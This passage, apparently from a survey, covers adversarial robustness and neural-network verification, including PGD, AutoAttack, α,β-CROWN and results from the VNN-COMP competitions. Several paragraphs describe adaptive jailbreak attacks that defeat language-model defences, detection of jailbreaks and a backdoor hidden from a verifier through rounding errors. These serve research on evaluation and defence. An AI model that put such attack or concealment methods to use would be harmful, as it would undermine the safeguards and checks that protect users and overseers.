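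Random starts help an attack when the gradient at the original input is zero. At (−1, 0.5) in the example network, both ReLUs are inactive, the class is B and the gradient is 0, so a gradient attack that starts there never moves. But the square of points within 0.3 of this input contains a small triangle of class A in one corner, covering about 1.4 per cent of the square. A hundred random starts in the square have roughly a 75 per cent chance of landing in the triangle at least once.

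Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples instead of the original images. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images and 45.8 per cent after a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. When they restarted PGD many times, it kept reaching similar losses, which they took as a sign that other gradient attacks would not do much better. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, and Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier later found adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

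Many other defences of the time only hid the gradient, as defensive distillation had. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed that all nine resisted white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

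They adapted the attack to the way each defence hid its gradient. If a defence processed the image with a step that had no useful gradient, they used a smooth approximation of that step when computing gradients. If a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random choices, as Athalye had done for the 3D-printed turtle. PGD training did not hide its gradients, and the attacks did not refute the claims made for it.

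They also listed ways to spot a faulty evaluation. More steps should make an attack stronger, and an attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who cannot. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should always succeed. If a published evaluation fails one of these checks, the attack probably failed for a reason unrelated to robustness.

Adapting an attack to every defence takes skill and time, and people who propose a defence have little reason to try hard to break it. In 2020 Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a loss that stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 100, which avoids the failure that had made distillation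 look strong. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth makes random changes to square patches without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and for all but one they found lower accuracy than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

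RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues also started in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It generally excludes models that choose answers at random or have no useful gradients, because a fixed set of attacks can easily make them look more robust than they are. It also lowers a listed model's score when someone finds a stronger attack on it. These rules address many of the problems with earlier evaluations.

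Robustness has improved slowly since then. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8 grey levels. Based on how accuracy grew with model size and data, they predicted it would level off near 90 per cent. From a small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent, because some of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object. The benchmark still counts the original label as correct for those images, though it arguably isn't, so even this small norm ball is a slightly faulty specification.

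### From images to language models

Researchers had doubts about norms well before language models became the main subject. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, noted growing interest in other distances, such as one based on how much brightness moves within an image and how far, and called the choice of distance an open question. They also complained that papers on deep networks often did not specify who the attacker was and what they could do.

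A small distance from an original input no longer describes the attacker's limits when the target is a language model. Someone who wants a chatbot to give forbidden help can write anything, which is closer to the position of the spammers of 2004, who could also rewrite their messages. Success is also harder to define than it is for images, which have one correct label, at least in principle, because people can disagree about whether a long answer is harmful or useful to a criminal.

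Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on language models has moved to problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to measure. Defending against small perturbations of images remains an unsolved problem after a decade of work, even though researchers agree on how to define it. They warn that another decade could pass without meaningful progress on the newer problems.

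Their most convincing argument is about evaluation. Gradient attacks work well on images because pixel values can change gradually, but text changes one token at a time, so the gradient is a much poorer guide. Automated attacks may therefore miss failures that a skilled person finds, and surviving them is weaker evidence that a defence works than surviving PGD is for an image classifier. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model also makes mistakes. Companies also change their models and filters, so outsiders may be unable to repeat earlier tests.

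Defences for language models have failed as image defences did, when attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 recent defences and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The remedy is again to test each defence against an attacker who knows about it, but no standard set of attacks for text is as reliable as AutoAttack is for small changes to images.

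Metamorphic testing has been easier to carry over, because it needs only a relation between outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues tested language systems by making changes to the text that should not affect the answer. For example, they replaced one place name with another in a review and checked that the system gave the same positive or negative rating. The tester still has to decide which changes should not affect the answer, as DeepTest's inventors did with fog and rotation.

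Coverage has been harder to transfer to language models. In 2019, Sekhon and Fleming objected that one set of criteria, based on pairs of conditions, assumed fully connected networks and did not extend to networks with attention, the mechanism today's language models depend on. Zhou, Li and colleagues applied coverage measures to language models in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024). They found that ordinary requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, produced clearly different activations, and they used the difference to detect jailbreaks. Activations are therefore useful for recognising known kinds of attack, but this does not show that a test set with higher coverage finds more failures. The detection method may also do worse against attacks designed to evade it, as detectors of adversarial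 images did.

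## 2019 to 2026: what became of the early proofs

Verification has fared better than coverage since 2018. The leading verifiers now run fast approximate bounds inside an exact search.

### Branch and bound

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018), Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues showed that the SMT and mixed-integer methods of 2017 are all forms of branch and bound, a standard technique in optimisation. The verifier quickly computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead. If the bound is above 0, the property holds. If the verifier finds an input with a lead at or below 0, the property is false. If neither happens, it splits the problem into two smaller ones and bounds each in the same way.

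Take the example network at (1, 0.5), and let each input change by up to 0.45. The class is still A everywhere in this larger square, but the straight-line bound is too loose to prove it. The second unit's input z₂ now runs from −0.4 to 1.4, and the line gives only s ≥ −0.1. So we split on the second unit:

- If it is active, s = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
- If it is inactive, s = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6.

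Both bounds are above 0, which completes the proof. A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the range of x₁ in half at 1 proves the property for the right half, but the bound for the left half is still −0.03, so that half must be split again. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as those of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which have five. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving one pixel's range barely changes the bound.

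Bunel and colleagues combined the best parts of earlier methods and reported a hundredfold speed-up. Their framework also separated the choice of how to bound from the choice of where to split, which earlier tools had tied together, so later researchers could improve each on its own.

Marabou (Katz, Huang and colleagues, 2019) was the direct successor to Reluplex. It still used the simplex algorithm and split a ReLU into its two linear cases only when repairs failed. It added support for other piecewise-linear units such as max-pooling, bounds written in terms of the network's inputs, and a mode that divides the input region among many processors.

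Pulina and Tacchella, who created the 2010 verifier NEVER, also returned to the subject. With Guidotti, they built pyNeVer (2021), a Python library for training and verifying networks, and NeVer2, which adds a graphical interface. Neither tool was ranked in the main verification competition in 2025 or 2026, but Pulina and Tacchella also helped develop VNN-LIB, the format used to state properties in that competition.

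### Optimising the bounds

The most successful verifier of recent years is α,β-CROWN, which builds on the 2018 CROWN method. The α and β in its name refer to two sets of adjustable numbers.

The α's are the slopes of the lower lines. Suppose we want to prove that s never exceeds 1.7 in our original square, within 0.3 of (1, 0.5). This needs a lower bound on h₂, and any line h₂ ≥ αz₂ with α between 0 and 1 is valid. It gives

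$$s\ \le\ (x_1+x_2) - \alpha(x_1-x_2)\ \le\ 2.1 - 0.5\,\alpha$$

With α = 0 the bound is 2.1 and the proof fails. With α = 1 the bound is 1.6, which is the true maximum. DeepPoly's fixed rule would give the right slope here, but in a deep network the best slope for one unit depends on all the others. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights.

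The β's, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), put the information from a split to use. In the inactive case above, we bounded x₁ + x₂ over the whole square and ignored the fact that z₂ ≤ 0. Since z₂ is never positive in this case, adding βz₂ with β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, so

$$s\ \ge\ (x_1+x_2)+\beta(x_1-x_2)\ \ge\ 0.6+0.5\,\beta \qquad (0\le\beta\le 1)$$

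At β = 1 the bound rises from 0.6 to 1.1, the exact minimum for this case. Every permitted α and β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them as soon as the bound is good enough. The calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for many subproblems at once. This is difficult with a linear-program solver. Later versions of α,β-CROWN also add constraints that link several units, split on nonlinear units other than ReLUs, and use mixed-integer programming on small networks.

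### The annual competition

Since 2020, an annual contest called VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on the same problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. As Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the organisers run every tool themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. On each benchmark (a set of related problems), the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others get a score in proportion to their points. The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the rest go into an extended track.

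In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew, and the competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table covers the regular track.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Problems | 2,699 | 3,373 |
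| Solved by the winner | 2,575 (α,β-CROWN) | 3,164 (α,β-CROWN) |
| Solved by the runner-up | 2,437 (NeuralSAT) | 3,108 (Vibecheck) |
| Solved by third place | 2,092 (PyRAT) | 2,679 (PyRAT) |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and its score came within 3 per cent of the winner's.

Reluplex took 110 hours to check a single property across the ACAS Xu networks. The competition uses 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them in 2025, and three did in 2026, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. In 2026, α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of the problems. Part of the speedup comes from better hardware.

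The overall success rate, about 94 per cent for the 2026 winner, is less informative. Almost a third of the 2026 problems concern networks with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The winner's own team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and participants can tune their tools to each benchmark in advance. Results are also hard to compare between years because many benchmarks draw their inputs at random. On two image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 dataset, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems in 2025 and 160 in 2026. On a classifier for TinyImageNet, the number it solved rose only from 175 to 177.

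Robustness proofs for networks trained to be provable can still take a long time. One 2026 benchmark comes from six such networks, on which α,β-CROWN had tried 60,000 proofs with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5 per cent timed out. These are two of the networks, both for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2 grey levels:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
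| Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Seven-layer, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

These results don't show which network is more robust. The wider network looks less robust, but if all the unfinished proofs succeeded, it would reach 74.61 per cent, compared with 72.62 per cent for the other.

### Large networks and language models

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. In both years, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. But these problems range from allowing one pixel to change to allowing all 150,528 input values to change, and a network is much easier to verify when most of its input is fixed. Similarly, a network with 68 million parameters that generates and then evaluates road images has only five inputs.

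By comparison, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Language models are also transformers, which are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Attention multiplies activations together and passes the results through a softmax, so a verifier cannot split the calculation into finitely many linear pieces.

The transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify CIFAR-10 images and get about 60 per cent of ordinary images right. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with something easier to verify. α,β-CROWN proved robustness to changes of one grey level for 125 of 200 images in 2025 and 123 in 2026. The set contains only fairly hard cases, because its designers removed images that a simple bound could already certify.

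In 2026 another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200. No other tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed every image on which a strong PGD attack succeeded, so a false claim would be hard to disprove. ACT's ten wrong answers on other benchmarks are a reason to treat this result with caution.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) bounded how much changing one or two words of a text could affect the output of small sentiment classifiers. It let the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, vary within a small ball. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended such proofs to replacing words with synonyms.

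In the competition's language benchmark, an existing language model turns each sentence into an embedding, and a small ReLU network classifies the embedding, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. Verifiers check only the small network, so they do not have to handle a transformer. The designers made many rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing their embeddings. The verifier then checks whether the network gives the right class throughout the box. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these 1,080 properties and refuted 662. However, a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

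In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how small transformers find the largest number in a short list, and used this understanding to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible lists. They found that small unexplained errors accumulate in the proofs, which is a serious obstacle to applying the method to larger models. No one has come close to proving a comparable property of a model like GPT-3.

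### When the proof is wrong

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for images that the complete mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues had certified as robust. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then searched near the boundary for a perturbation that the network misclassified when run in floating-point arithmetic. They deliberately used borderline images, so their results do not show how often ordinary proofs fail.

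In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues attacked the same tool with networks built for the purpose. These networks combined very large and very small numbers, so rounding inside the verifier lost small quantities that the class depended on. The verifier therefore computed a robustness completely different from the real one. The researchers also used this trick to hide from the verifier a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes the network's answer. Very small random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected other attacks to be possible.

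A verifier can partly address rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as DeepPoly does, so that its own rounding never makes a bound too tight. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness for calculations on ordinary processors. But the deployed network also rounds, in ways that depend on its hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect differences in rounding and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

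Rounding also causes trouble when nobody is attacking the verifier. In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the tools twice, first counting only exact violations and then also accepting those within a millionth:

| Tool | Wrong answers, exact rule | Wrong answers, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|
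| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox works mainly by sampling, and its developer does not claim that its "holds" answers are sound. The errors of CORA and NeuralSAT are more worrying. In one benchmark, based on SoundnessBench, all 50 properties had hidden counterexamples, yet CORA declared 18 of them proved and NeuralSAT 12. Both tools earned points for these answers under the exact rule.

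For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the check again. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the permitted region, and only an exact violation can prove another tool wrong. Eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one wrong answer. Agate gave 955, and its developer blamed part of its poor showing on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made one error, on SoundnessBench, and the penalty let Vibecheck win that benchmark. Vibecheck had no recorded errors, but it may have made some that went undetected, because the organisers usually learn of a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

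In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues modified Marabou so that users would not have to rely on the verifier's code. Each "holds" answer comes with a certificate that a much simpler program can check. The certificate lists the splits and, for each final case, the numbers to multiply the constraints by so that they add up to an obvious contradiction. Our proof for changes of up to 0.45 needs one split. In the active case, a counterexample would need 2x₂ ≤ 0, but twice the constraint x₂ ≥ 0.05 gives 2x₂ ≥ 0.1. In the inactive case, it would need x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, but adding x₁ ≥ 0.55 and x₂ ≥ 0.05 gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.6. The checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions, without repeating the search.

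On ACAS Xu, Marabou produced certificates in almost all cases with little extra work. But a certificate can get very long if the proof needs many splits. It also describes exact arithmetic, so the objection of Szász and colleagues still applies. The competition's organisers describe mandatory certificates as a long-term goal. For a verifier written largely by an AI system, such as Vibecheck, a certificate would let users check a proof without trusting or even reading the code.

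### Better properties than a small ball

Goodfellow and Papernot objected to small norm balls because even a reliable verifier can prove something of little use. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) used sampling and optimisation to find tight linear bounds on each pixel's value as an image rotates, shifts or changes size, which a standard verifier can then use.

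The competition has a related benchmark about a robot's camera moving indoors. For each movement, its designers computed the range of values that each pixel could take. In 2026 the best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. The ranges also allow images that no camera position would produce, so some of the counterexamples may not be real views.

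Another benchmark uses a neural network, called a generator, as part of the specification. The generator learns to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the classifier on every image the generator can produce within a small range of settings. Six tools solved all 72 problems in 2026. These proofs cover realistic changes only as far as the generator has learned them correctly.

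For control systems, the property can describe the whole system, for example that an aircraft following a network's advice never collides with another. Katz and colleagues had left proving such properties for future work. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) did this for simpler networks inspired by the ACAS X family. They used verifiers to find which advice was possible in each small region of positions and speeds, computed every position the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this until the encounter ended. They could prove the systems safe under certain limits on how the aircraft move, but under looser limits they could not rule out unsafe encounters.

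The competition includes a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone and a function V that acts like a measure of energy. If V falls at every step, the drone settles at its target. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems about this controller, proving 68 and refuting 12. The combined network has only 275 parameters. A small neural network approximates the physics of flight, so the proofs may not hold for a real drone if that approximation is inaccurate.

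In another benchmark, the verifier must determine whether a system that starts in a safe state stays safe. The property covers the system's entire permitted range of states, just as NEVER's limits on its robot arm covered every permitted input. Checking the whole range is practical because the systems have only two to six state variables. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 problems, and half of the properties were false.

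Some global properties, such as global robustness, compare a network's outputs for two inputs. The competition's original format could not express such properties directly, but VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can. Four tools found counterexamples to every property in a new set of 50 problems about monotonicity in ACAS Xu.

In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, published a joint report on using formal methods to help assure learned systems. Collins also gave the competition three networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last before it needs maintenance. The properties to verify include local robustness, monotonicity, and limits on the estimate under stated conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in 2026. Collins describes the networks as a realistic use case for future avionics, but the competition results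 are not a certification. In a second Collins benchmark, whose network takes about 1.2 million input values, the tools refuted all six properties.
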